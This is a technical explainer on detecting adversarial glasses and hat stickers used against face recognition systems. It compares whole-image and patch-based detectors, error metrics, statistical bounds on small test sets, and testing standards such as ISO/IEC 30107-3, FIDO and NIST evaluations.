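# Whole-image and patch-based detection of adversarial accessories in face recognition

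## Adversarial accessories and the detector placed before a face recogniser

A face recognition system uses a picture of a person's face to identify them or check that they are who they claim to be. Its uses include unlocking phones, approving bank payments and checking travellers at borders. An adversarial accessory is a worn or attached object, such as a pair of glasses or a sticker on a hat, with a pattern computed to make the system fail. The wearer may want to avoid being recognised or to pass for another person.

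One defence puts a second neural network, the detector, in front of the face recogniser to reject pictures that look attacked. Xie, Luo and Lu (2023), in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*, compared two ways of building the detector. A whole-image detector gives the full face picture one score. A patch detector cuts the picture into pieces and scores each one. In their version, it rejects the picture if any piece looks attacked.

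### From a camera picture to a match

Face recognition follows a fixed sequence of steps. A camera takes a picture, and a face-finding network draws a box around the face. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and shifts, turns and scales the picture until they sit in standard positions. Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, found faces with a common network called MTCNN and aligned each one to a square of 112 by 112 pixels. Alignment can improve accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, cite the well-known recogniser FaceNet, whose accuracy rose from 98.87% to 99.63% when its developers added alignment.

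The face recogniser is a network that turns the aligned picture into an embedding, a list of numbers (usually several hundred) that represents the face. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart. The system stores an embedding for everyone it is meant to recognise. It compares the new embedding either with a single stored one, for example to check whether the person is the phone's owner, or with all of them to find out who the person is.

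The usual measure for the comparison is cosine similarity. For two images *a* and *b* with embeddings $e_a$ and $e_b$,

$$\mathrm{Sim}(a,b)=\frac{e_a\cdot e_b}{\|e_a\|_2\,\|e_b\|_2}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that only their direction counts. For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers. If the stored one is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A stranger whose embedding is (4, −3) scores 12 − 12 = 0. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

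Before the attack, the photos that Pautov and colleagues used scored between 0.65 and 0.70 against the right person and below 0.30 against the people they later tried to impersonate. A recognition system declares a match when the score reaches a set threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would separate these scores, but operators choose different thresholds. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, give a range of 0.328 to 0.823 for ArcFace, then the leading public recogniser, on one benchmark. The false match rate is one in ten at the low end of that range and one in a thousand at the high end. At the high end, Pautov and colleagues' photos would not have matched even the people in them. Whether an attack with an accessory succeeds therefore depends partly on the threshold the operator picks.

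### What makes an accessory different

Attacks on a recogniser have two aims. In dodging, the attacker tries to avoid being matched to themselves by pushing the similarity to their own stored embedding below the threshold. In impersonation, the attacker tries to be matched to a particular other person, for example to unlock that person's phone, by pushing the similarity to that person's embedding above the threshold. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, who introduced adversarial glasses in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), expected dodging to be easier because any wrong answer is enough. Dodging is not always malicious, and they point out that people might use it to protect their privacy from surveillance.

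Adversarial accessories, like printed photos, replayed videos and masks, are presentation attacks, meaning attempts to mislead a biometric system through what its camera sees. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists both adversarial glasses and 3D masks as presentation attacks. But a photo or video replaces the attacker's face with a copy of another. According to Sharif and colleagues, anti-spoofing measures such as liveness detection largely stop attacks with masks and downloaded face images. Liveness detection checks that a living person is in front of the camera, so it is unlikely to detect an attacker who is there in person wearing printed glasses.

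An accessory also differs from the better-known kind of adversarial example, a change to the pixels of a digital file that is too faint for a human to notice. Sharif and colleagues fooled the recogniser in every attempt by changing the pixels of the face by an average of 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255. They also found that printing and scanning a pattern adds an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times the size of that perturbation. A faint perturbation is therefore a threat where the attacker can edit the file after the picture is taken, which most people standing in front of a camera cannot do.

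An accessory gets round this by giving up on being faint. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the attacked picture as

$$x^{adv}=(1-\mathcal{M})\cdot x+\mathcal{M}\cdot p$$

where $x$ is the ordinary picture, $p$ is the pattern, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a mask with the value 1 on the accessory and 0 everywhere else. Outside the mask nothing changes. Inside it the pattern replaces the picture altogether, and each pixel may take any value from 0 to 255. The glasses frames of 2016 covered about 6.5% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or some 3,260 pixels out of 50,176.

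The attacker is therefore confined to a small area but can change it by any amount, the reverse of the usual limits. Xie and colleagues complain, with some justification, that many existing defences look for slight noise spread over the whole image and cope badly with larger changes. The reversal partly helps a detector, because the pattern is visible.

### The printed glasses and the hat sticker

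Sharif and colleagues tested their glasses on themselves. Three of them wore printed frames in front of a camera, and two recognisers, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, classified the pictures. All three wearers dodged recognition in at least 80% of their pictures. The lowest figure came from a wearer who could not dodge the smaller recogniser at all with the standard frames, and reached 80% only with bigger ones that covered 10% of the picture. The team guessed that the recogniser had come to associate glasses with him because he was the only person wearing them in its training data.

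Impersonation was less consistent. Each wearer had two randomly assigned targets. Four of the six pairings succeeded in at least 87% of pictures, and the other two in about one in six. When the team also required the recogniser to be confident in its answer, as a careful operator would, those two dropped to zero, two of the others fell to 48% and 75%, and the remaining two stayed at 100%. All the tests took place indoors under controlled light, and the recognisers chose from a short fixed list of people instead of comparing embeddings.

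Komkov and Petiushko attacked a stronger recogniser, ArcFace. They put a printed sticker on the hats of ten people aged 5 to 36 and measured how similar each person still was to their own stored embedding. In most cases the sticker cut the similarity by more than 0.5. Only one person stayed above 0.2, which is well under even the loosest threshold in the range they give. The two smaller drops were for children under ten, who had started from lower scores. Four of the ten also posed with their heads tilted or turned and under different lighting. The attack still worked, but less strongly, and they call this test set "crucially small". They aimed only at dodging, and they reported similarities instead of a success rate because a success rate depends on the threshold.

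Adversarial glasses can affect ArcFace too, but the margin is small. With the pair that Pautov and colleagues printed, the wearer's similarity to himself fell to about 0.31 and his similarity to the target rose to about 0.36, on five test photos. A system with a threshold of 0.33 would have accepted him as the target, but at a threshold of 0.4 it would have matched him to neither person.

Researchers continue to study adversarial accessories, including the stickers and masks catalogued in *Face De-Identification* (2026). *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) finds that most known attacks with clothing or accessories still use printed adversarial patterns. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that adversarial glasses and stickers are sensitive to how the camera captures them, and that not every user can produce a good enough copy.

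Xie and colleagues based their test attacks on these two objects, but pasted the patterns into image files instead of photographing people wearing them. With ArcFace as the recogniser, their averages were as follows.

| Cosine similarity | No attack | Hat sticker | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To oneself (dodging) | 1 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| To the chosen target (impersonation) | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

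The first row shows a similarity of 1 because each picture is compared with itself, which overstates the starting similarity. The dodging attacks are still clearly strong. The impersonation attacks with glasses are less clearly so, since their average of 0.31 is below the whole range of thresholds that Komkov and Petiushko quote. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different versions of ArcFace, but it suggests that many of those pictures would not have fooled a working system even without a detector.

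### Why not fix the recogniser itself?

The obvious alternative to a detector is adversarial training, in which the recogniser is trained on attacked pictures until it gets them right. But a retrained network produces different embeddings for the same face. The stored embeddings can then no longer be compared properly with new ones, so the operator has to compute them all again. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, call this backfilling. *FastFill* (2023) describes it as requiring a lot of computation, and *Privacy-Preserving Model Upgrades with Bidirectional Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (2022) raises a worse case, in which privacy rules kept the operator from storing the original photos, so the embeddings can't be recomputed.

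This objection is weaker than it was, because Shen and colleagues trained recognisers whose new embeddings can be compared directly with the old ones without a loss of accuracy. However, they were aiming at ordinary upgrades, such as larger training sets and better network designs, not resistance to attack.

The other objection is that adversarial training tends to protect against the attacks in the training set and little else. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that recognisers trained this way did well against one simple attack, but their performance varied widely against others. These attacks were digital perturbations, not accessories. For physical attacks, Xie and colleagues cite an earlier adversarially trained model that reached about 85% accuracy on a set of only ten people.

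A separate detector avoids the first problem because it outputs yes or no and has no stored embeddings to keep consistent, so an operator can replace it without changing the recogniser. It can still have the second problem, because it is also trained on examples of attacks and may miss unfamiliar ones.

Placing a detector before the face recogniser also has drawbacks. Every picture must pass through an extra network, and the detector will sometimes reject an ordinary face. A rejection doesn't identify the person. This hardly matters at a locked door, which stays shut, but a surveillance operator looking for a particular person learns only that someone in view may be wearing an adversarial accessory.

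### How much the attacker knows

The detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker can try to fool both it and the recogniser. The attacker's success depends on what they know. Xie and colleagues test three levels of knowledge, and in all of them they assume the attacker has a recogniser to compute the pattern against.

| Attack | Knows how the detector inspects images | Has the detector's trained weights |
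|---|---|---|
| Detector-unaware | No | No |
| Strategy-leaked | Yes | No |
| Model-leaked | Yes | Yes |

A detector-unaware attacker computes a pattern against the recogniser alone. In a strategy-leaked attack, the attacker knows how the detector works, for example that it cuts each picture into nine equal pieces. The attacker can then prepare a pattern against a stand-in detector that does the same, hoping the pattern will also work against the real one. A model-leaked attacker has the real detector and needs no stand-in. Xie and colleagues think the strategy-leaked attack is the most likely in practice, because attackers can probably guess how a detector works but can hardly guess its weights. That seems right, at least for a defence whose design has been published.

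Xie and colleagues call the detector-unaware attack "white-box" because the attacker knows the recogniser's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and includes adaptive attacks, which take the defences into account. By that definition, only the model-leaked attack is white-box, and the strategy-leaked attack falls somewhere between full knowledge and none. A high detection rate against "white-box" attacks in Xie and colleagues' study is therefore a result against the least informed of their three attackers.

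### The whole face or pieces of it?

Xie and colleagues observe that researchers had rarely questioned inspecting the image as a whole. They argue for cutting it into patches because an attacker computes a pattern to work as one piece, and cutting breaks it apart. The detector also needs to flag only one patch to catch the attack.

Another, simpler advantage is that the accessory takes up more of the detector's input. If glasses covering 6.5% of a picture lay entirely within the middle row of a three-by-three grid, they would fill 19.5% of that row.

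However, a patch detector loses context. A whole-image detector receives a dark, busy shape across a nose and two eyes, where glasses belong, while a patch detector may receive only a corner of a frame and some cheek. Classifying nine patches separately also creates nine chances to reject an innocent person and requires more computation for each picture.

Using patches may make the attacker's job less difficult than Xie and colleagues suggest. They say that fooling many patches at once is "exponentially difficult" compared with fooling one image, which would follow if the attacker's chance of fooling each patch were independent of the others. But the same network, with the same weights, scores all nine patches, so a trick that works on one may well work on its neighbours.

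## How detection rates and false acceptances are counted

A detector can let an attack through or reject an ordinary face, and any comparison of whole-image and patch detectors must count both errors. Researchers use several names for each count, and some of these names mean different things in different papers.

### The same words for different things

Xie and colleagues report a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of ordinary face images that the detector accepts, and a false-acceptance rate (FAR), the share of attack images that it accepts. A better detector has a higher TPR and a lower FAR.

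In this study, a TPR of 100% means only that the detector rejected none of the ordinary faces. A detector that accepted every picture would also score 100%. Readers could mistake this figure for the share of attacks caught, because many papers on detecting attacks treat the attack as the "positive" case, the way a medical test treats the disease. Xie and colleagues also use the terms inconsistently. Their introduction quotes a false-positive rate of 9.91% for an earlier detector, which is the share of ordinary pictures that detector flagged, but by their own definition a false positive would be an accepted attack.

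The international standard for testing such detectors, ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), uses clumsier names that are harder to misread. Its number is ISO/IEC 30107-3. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector takes for ordinary presentations. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of ordinary presentations that it takes for attacks. The conversion is short:

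$$\mathrm{BPCER}=1-\mathrm{TPR},\qquad \mathrm{APCER}=\mathrm{FAR}$$

A TPR of 99.81% is therefore a BPCER, or false-rejection rate, of 0.19%. The second equation gives the study slightly too much credit, because the standard counts presentations to a camera and Xie and colleagues' accessories existed only in image files.

Other papers report one rate at a fixed value of the other. *Look Locally Infer Globally* (Deb and Jain, 2020) reports a true detection rate of 65% at a false detection rate of 2% for a detector tested on 13 kinds of attack, each missing from its training data. In the standard's terms, that is an APCER of 35% at a BPCER of 2%.

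FAR also has an older meaning, which describes the recogniser. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of an industry group that certifies biometric login systems, defines it as the share of "zero-effort" impostors the system accepts. These impostors show their own face and hope to match someone else. The rulebook adds that this rate "does not provide any information" about dedicated attacks. A recogniser could accept only one zero-effort impostor in 10,000 and still accept everyone wearing adversarial glasses. Calling this rate "match FAR" helps avoid confusing it with the detector's FAR, which cannot be calculated from it.

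The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) covers the whole system. It is the share of impersonation attacks that get past the detector and then match the target. If a detector lets through 10% of attacks with glasses, and the recogniser matches 30% of those to the target, the IAPAR is 3%. Xie and colleagues report only how often attacks get past the detector, so their FAR for glasses probably includes many weak impersonation attacks that the recogniser would have rejected.

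| Term | What it measures | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, as Xie and colleagues use it | Ordinary images accepted | 1 − BPCER |
| FAR, as Xie and colleagues use it | Attacks accepted by the detector | APCER |
| True detection rate | Attacks caught | 1 − APCER |
| False detection rate | Ordinary images rejected | BPCER |
| Equal error rate | Both error rates, at the threshold where they are equal | APCER = BPCER |
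| ACER (average classification error rate) | Mean of the two error rates | (APCER + BPCER) / 2 |
| IAPAR | Impersonation attacks accepted by detector and recogniser together | None from detector rates alone |
| Match FAR | Strangers matched without any attack | None |

The standard also requires a separate APCER for each "species" of attack, meaning a class of objects made by one production method. In an ISO/IEC example with ten species, one system catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an overall rate of 90%. Another catches 85% of the attacks from each species. The first system has the better average but is worse for security, because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time.

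Xie and colleagues give separate rates for hats and glasses in their main experiments, but each rate pools dodging with impersonation. A FAR of 5% could mean that the detector missed 5% of each type of attack, or that it missed 10% of the dodging attacks and none of the impersonation attacks. The difference would matter to a bank, which mostly fears impersonation.

### Every rate depends on a threshold

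A detector's yes or no starts as a score. In Xie and colleagues' study the score is the network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a picture or patch contains an attack. For a whole-image detector, the rule is to reject the picture if the score $s$ reaches a threshold $T$. The two error rates are then

$$\mathrm{FRR}(T)=\frac{\text{ordinary images with } s\ge T}{\text{all ordinary images}},\qquad \mathrm{FAR}(T)=\frac{\text{attack images with } s<T}{\text{all attack images}}$$

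where FRR is the false-rejection rate. Take five ordinary pictures with scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and five attacks with scores of 0.30, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5 the detector rejects no ordinary picture and misses one attack, so the FRR is 0% and the FAR 20%. At 0.25 it catches every attack but rejects one ordinary picture, which swaps the two figures. At 0.35 it makes one mistake of each kind, and the equal error rate is 20%. The network is the same throughout.

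A threshold of 0 would reject everybody and bring the FAR to zero, so a low FAR is informative only alongside the false-rejection rate. Together, the two rates describe the detector at a single threshold. Plotting them over all thresholds gives a curve. The curves of two detectors can cross, so the detector with the lower false-rejection rate at one FAR may have the higher one at another.

They do cross in practice. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 detectors from 45 developers for NIST on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 ordinary presentations. They report how many attacks each detector misses when it may reject 1% of ordinary images, and how many ordinary images it rejects when it may miss 1% of attacks. For one undisclosed kind of impersonation attack, the leaders were:

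| Detector | Attacks missed at 1% false rejections | Ordinary images rejected at 1% missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| kakao-001 | 7% | 10.5% |
| iproov-000 | 47% or more | 6.9% |

The miss rate for iproov-000 is given as "47% or more" because it did not make the top ten on that measure, and the tenth detector missed 47%. An airport that needs to avoid stopping many honest travellers should prefer kakao-001, while iproov-000 is better for a bank that would rather inconvenience customers than let a thief in.

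Single-number summaries hide how a detector's errors divide between missed attacks and false rejections. Busch (2024), convenor of the working group behind the ISO/IEC standard, tells testers in the talk *Presentation Attack Detection* not to use the equal error rate or the half-total error rate, which is the mean of the two error rates. The same objection applies to ACER. A detector that misses 10% of attacks and rejects no genuine users has an ACER of 5%, and so does one that misses no attacks and rejects 10% of genuine users. Busch recommends fixing the APCER and reporting the BPCER at that level. "BPCER20", for instance, is the BPCER at an APCER of 5%, or one attack in 20. Fixing the false-rejection rate and comparing the attacks missed works equally well, as long as the same method is used for both detectors.

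Xie and colleagues give one pair of rates per detector, with no curve, and don't state the probability threshold. The usual choice for a two-class network would be 0.5. Their patch detectors also have a second threshold, the number of suspicious patches needed to reject the picture, which they set at one. So even with the same probability threshold, a whole-image detector and a patch detector may be working at different points on their curves.

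This damages the comparison less than it could have. In Xie and colleagues' main experiments, every detector had a false-rejection rate between 0 and 1.33%, so the patch detectors did not get their lower FARs by rejecting large numbers of ordinary faces. But where the curve is steep, a small increase in false rejections can greatly reduce the number of missed attacks. The iProov detector's miss rate fell from at least 47% to 1% while its false rejections rose by about six percentage points. In a strategy-leaked test, one of Xie and colleagues' whole-image detectors missed almost half the hat attacks while rejecting only one ordinary picture. A lower threshold might have caught most of those missed attacks with only a few extra rejections, or it might have caught hardly any, and the published pair of rates is not enough to tell.

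### What 526 faces can show

The study's test set has 526 ordinary images, one per person, so each rejected image lowers the TPR by 0.19 percentage points, and a reported TPR of 99.81% means that one image was rejected. For each kind of attack, Xie and colleagues attacked every face twice, once for dodging and once for impersonation, making 1,052 attacks. Each missed attack adds 0.095 points to the false acceptance rate, which they round to 0.10.

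Several of their detectors missed no attacks at all. That doesn't make the true FAR zero. If a detector misses a share $p$ of all such attacks, the chance that it misses none of $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses in 1,052 attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the detector's miss rate is 0.28%. The attacks are not fully independent, since each face appears twice. If the two attacks on a face tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of attacks is closer to 526 and the bound rises towards 0.57%.

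The results on ordinary images are also uncertain. A detector that accepts all 526 could still have a true false-rejection rate of up to 0.57%, and one that rejects a single image could have a rate of up to about 0.9%. The difference between a TPR of 100% and one of 99.81% is well within chance, so detectors should not be ranked by it.

One of the random-patch detectors has a TPR of 99.43% in one experiment and 98.67% in another, or three rejections against seven, on what should be the same 526 ordinary pictures. The TPR of each whole-image and evenly cut detector that appears in both experiments doesn't change. Xie and colleagues don't comment on the difference. It probably arises because the random-patch detector cuts each picture at new random points on every run, so the same face can pass once and fail the next time. If so, a single run gives only an estimate of the detector's false-rejection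 rate, and an average over several runs would have been more informative.

Larger studies can have the same problem when they split their results by attack. Ngan and colleagues report a miss rate of "0 ± 0" for one detector against flexible silicone masks. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test results, which contained no misses, so every resample also had none. With 207 mask images, the formula above gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the miss rate.

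All of these bounds account only for chance in the choice of faces and attacks, and they assume that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. ISO/IEC warns that measured error rates don't carry over to a different set of attack objects, and that another laboratory with more skill or better materials may get a higher rate from the same species. Making the test set ten times larger would shrink the 0.28% but would not account for kinds of stickers missing from the test.

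### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a false-rejection rate of 0.5% can reject far more ordinary people than attackers. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 is an attack and that the detector catches every attack. In a million attempts, it rejects all 100 attacks and about 5,000 of the 999,900 ordinary faces. Only about 2% of its rejections are attacks, so a guard who investigates each one will question about 50 innocent people for every attacker.

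In general, if a share $\pi$ of attempts are attacks, the proportion of rejections that are real attacks is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{FAR})}{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{FAR})+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FRR}}$$

When attacks are this rare, the false-rejection rate mostly determines what share of rejections are real attacks. A detector that missed half the attacks would lower that share from 2% to 1%. To raise it to half, an operator would need a false-rejection rate of about 0.01%. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 ordinary pictures without a single rejection. Xie and colleagues' 526 pictures are far too few, since a detector that accepted all of them could still have this example's false-rejection rate of 0.5%.

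Statisticians use FDR to mean the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, which is 98% in the example. Deb and Jain use FDR to mean the false detection rate, which is 0.5%.

Whether 5,000 false rejections matter depends on what happens next. At a phone or a door, most people will try again or type a code, which takes a few seconds. But the rejections may not be spread evenly across users. If a detector mistakes someone's thick patterned frames for an adversarial accessory, it may well reject that person on every attempt, even if the average rejection rate is low.

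### What testers demand now

The FIDO Alliance sets separate limits for the two kinds of false acceptance. At the strictest level for devices such as phones, the match FAR must stay below one in 10,000, while the IAPAR may be as high as 7%, which is 700 times more. For remote identity checks, where a system compares a person's face with their identity document over the internet, the system may accept at most 7% of attacks from any one species and must accept fewer than 4% of all attacks together. The laboratory tests 14 species, and the vendor must keep one threshold throughout so that it can't use a strict setting for the attacks and a lenient one for customers.

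FIDO also accounts for chance more carefully than most research papers do. For false rejections and false acceptances of zero-effort impostors, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval must meet the limit, so a low measured rate from a small test is not enough. For attacks, only the measured rate must meet the limit.

These attack limits count only impersonation. That makes sense for a phone, since a thief wants to be accepted as its owner, but it leaves out dodging, which makes up half of Xie and colleagues' attacks. NIST does test for dodging, which it calls evasion. Only 27 of the 82 detectors were tested on that task, and on attacks used in both tasks, they were generally worse at detecting evasion than impersonation.

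Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that qualified trust service providers, companies whose electronic signatures and certificates have special legal standing in the EU, must complete biometric testing by the end of 2026. The tests follow rules from ETSI, a European standards body, and cover presentation attacks, the recogniser's accuracy, and injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds a fake video into the system without using its camera. However, the European Commission (2025) regulation that adopts the ETSI standard for checking the identity of people who receive qualified certificates applies only from 19 August 2027. That standard is also about to change, and its successor was still a draft in July 2026, according to Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461*.

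The European rules for presentation attacks rely on the ISO/IEC standard. LSTI's *What is the ETSI TS 119 461 standard?*, a guide from a certification body, explains that a specialised laboratory must test the detector under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and that auditors use the resulting FAR and APCER as evidence. This FAR is presumably the match FAR, since it is listed beside APCER. A reader used to Xie and colleagues' terms would take FAR and APCER for the same number.

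None of this guarantees a test with adversarial accessories. A laboratory can include them, but the examples LSTI gives are masks and photos. NIST used nine kinds of attack and has named three: flexible silicone masks, protective face masks, and photos on paper or a screen. It withholds the other six to discourage developers from tuning their detectors to them. All nine are publicly documented, so adversarial glasses could be one of the six. FIDO requires laboratories to record the result for each attack species separately, so an operator worried about printed glasses should ask to see those results before trusting the certificate.

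## Detectors that judge the whole image at once

A whole-image detector is usually a standard image classifier that labels each image "ordinary" or "attack". Xie and colleagues call theirs Basic. They built separate versions of it on ResNet-18, Inception-v3, MobileNet-v3-small and VGG-11.

### From a face to one probability

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-18, the smallest of its networks for sorting photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. As a detector, ResNet-18 receives the aligned face as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Most of its layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a small square of weights across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position, so a high value marks a place where a particular visual feature appears. Later layers apply convolutions to the output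 of earlier ones, so they respond to more complicated features.

The first convolution produces a grid of 112 by 112 cells with 64 features in each. Further layers halve the grid four times, to 7 by 7, while the number of features grows to 512. The network then averages each feature over the 49 cells, which leaves 512 numbers for the entire face. A final layer turns these into a score $z$ and a probability of attack $p$:

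$$z=b+\sum_{k=1}^{512} w_k\left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} f_k(i)\right),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $f_k(i)$ is the value of feature $k$ in cell $i$, and $b$ is a constant. The weight $w_k$ is positive if the feature suggests an attack and negative if it suggests an ordinary face. One pass through ResNet-18 takes about 1.8 billion multiply-add operations.

Each of the 49 cells corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but its receptive field, the area that can influence it, is much larger. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), a defence for general image classifiers, gives a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels for the bigger ResNet-50. The same calculation for ResNet-18 gives 435 by 435, which is still wider than the picture. Pixels near the centre of the field influence the cell far more than those at its edge, so each cell mostly describes its own neighbourhood,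 with some information from the rest of the face.

### One label per picture

Xie and colleagues trained Basic on 1,834 ordinary faces and four attacked copies of each, one for every combination of hat or glasses with dodging or impersonation. That makes 7,336 attacked pictures, with patterns computed against the recogniser alone. Each picture has one label, $y=0$ for ordinary or $y=1$ for attacked. The paper doesn't name the loss it used for Basic, but the usual choice for two classes is cross-entropy:

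$$L=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

For an attacked picture, the loss is 0.11 if the detector gives a 0.9 probability of an attack, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. Training adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce the average loss.

Each training picture has a single label, which doesn't show where the accessory is. Deb and Jain argue that a network trained this way may lean towards calling a picture of someone in paper glasses ordinary, because most of the picture is ordinary face. When they tested paper glasses that were missing from the training data, a network that summarised the whole face had an equal error rate of 23.6%, against 12.4% for one that kept local scores.

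Basic's training set partly avoids this problem because every attacked picture is paired with the unaltered original. The person, lighting and background are the same in both, so only the accessory distinguishes them. However, the network doesn't have to learn what makes a pattern adversarial. Xie and colleagues pasted every hat pattern into one predefined area and every glasses pattern into another, with no harmless patterns in either area for comparison. A network could score well by flagging anything pasted across the forehead. That shortcut would matter little for stickers, which few people wear, but more for glasses. Adding harmless stickers and printed frames labeled "ordinary" would have shown whether Basic relies on it.

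### Does averaging hide a small accessory?

An accessory fills a smaller share of a whole picture than of a patch, and the final averaging step in ResNet-18 shows why that might matter. Suppose one feature has the value 10 in every cell that contains part of a printed pattern and 0 elsewhere. If the accessory affects 5 of the 49 cells, the average is

$$\frac{5\times 10+44\times 0}{49}\approx 1.02$$

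or about a tenth of the response in the affected cells. With a weight of 1 and a constant $b$ of −3, the score is −1.98 and the probability of attack is only 0.12.

But training sets the weight. If training raises it to 6, the same accessory scores 3.12 and the probability becomes 0.96. An ordinary face, for which the feature is 0 everywhere, stays at 0.05 with either weight. Dilution by a known factor is easy to undo, so dilution alone doesn't prevent high accuracy.

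A larger weight can't restore the difference between a strong response in a few cells and a weak one everywhere. In a grid of 49 cells, five cells at 10 and the rest at zero have the same average as all 49 at 1.02. If some ordinary faces produce a faint response all over, perhaps because of grainy lighting, a larger weight raises their scores too. The earlier layers would then have to learn to keep the feature at zero on ordinary skin and hair. A detector that took the highest cell instead of the average would not confuse these two patterns, although a single abnormally high cell could mislead it.

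The choice between averaging and taking the maximum often makes little difference. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) reports error rates of 35.0% with averaging and 35.6% with the maximum for the same object-classification network trained each way. The paper also notes that averaging the features and then weighting them gives the same score as weighting them in each cell and then adding up the cells. A network that averages therefore adds up local evidence, although it outputs only the total.

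The objects in those photographs were often large. In *Needles in Haystacks*, Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019) tested small ones by hiding a handwritten 3 among other digits on larger and larger canvases. With about 11,000 training pictures, their best networks did reasonably well when the 3 covered more than 0.3% of the canvas. Below that, they did poorly or no better than chance. On images of tissue with cancer cells, the limit was about 1%. Choosing between averaging, the maximum and two other methods made a difference only for very small objects, and the networks needed rapidly more training pictures as the object shrank.

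The adversarial glasses of 2016 covered 6.5% of the picture, more than six times the higher of these limits. Basic's training set, with 9,170 pictures, was only slightly smaller than the set of digits. Finding a 3 is a different task from finding an adversarial pattern, so the limits may not carry over exactly, but an accessory of this size does not look too small for a whole-image detector. Xie and colleagues' results also support this, because the only whole-image version that missed any familiar attacks, two hats out of 1,052, used VGG-11, which in its standard form does not average the grid.

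Small areas can even dominate an average. Xiang and colleagues computed patches covering 3% of the picture to mislead ResNet-50. On a set of photographs with ten kinds of object, the share of cells that pointed to the wrong answer rose from 15% to 56%, and the network misclassified 99% of the pictures. The patches produced extremely large values in some cells, which an average cannot suppress. These results show that averaging does not reliably suppress the effect of small areas. They don't show how strongly a detector responds to glasses designed to fool a recogniser, because the patches targeted the network that was classifying them.

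### What the rest of the picture adds

A whole-image detector needs only one pass and does not split the accessory across patches. It can also use context. For example, ordinary glasses have arms that run towards the ears, and a network with large receptive fields could learn to detect a printed frame that lacks them. Xie and colleagues did not test whether Basic uses such cues.

T-shirt attacks, in which an impostor wears a shirt printed with someone else's face, show the value of context more clearly. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) tested detectors that received only the cropped face and had no T-shirts in their training data. Two trained networks had equal error rates of 24% to 26%. The best method, which combined depth measurements with a model of what ordinary faces look like, still had a rate of 12.5%.

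*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* describes a much simpler method that uses the full camera frame. One existing network draws a box around each face, and another draws a box around each person. The detector measures the vertical distance between the top of the highest person box and the top of the lowest face box. A real face starts near the top of the body, while a printed one starts around the chest, so a large distance means an attack. Because the rule uses the lowest face, it works whether or not the wearer covers their real face.

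The researchers tested this on 1,608 attack pictures, using 100 different shirts, and on 152 ordinary pictures of 19 people. The scores of the two groups did not overlap. This is a large improvement, but with only 152 ordinary pictures, the true false-rejection rate could still be about 2%, or higher because the pictures show only 19 people. The researchers also chose the best threshold using the same pictures. The method assumes that only one person is in view, which is reasonable at an automated border gate but not in a crowd.

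This result is weaker evidence about Basic than it might seem, because the T-shirt rule is written by hand rather than learned from labelled attacks, and it uses a cue outside the face crop. Basic is a "whole-image" detector only in the sense that it receives the whole crop, after cropping and alignment have removed the body and any clue from the face's position. The rule would not help against adversarial glasses either, since the wearer's face is where it should be.

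### Comparing two versions of the recogniser

A detector can also judge a whole face by checking how the recogniser reached its answer. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector on the idea that a recogniser should identify people by their eyes, nose and mouth. If the recogniser relied on other features, the picture is suspicious. Unlike Basic, this detector needs no examples of attacks, so it isn't tied to the accessories in a training set.

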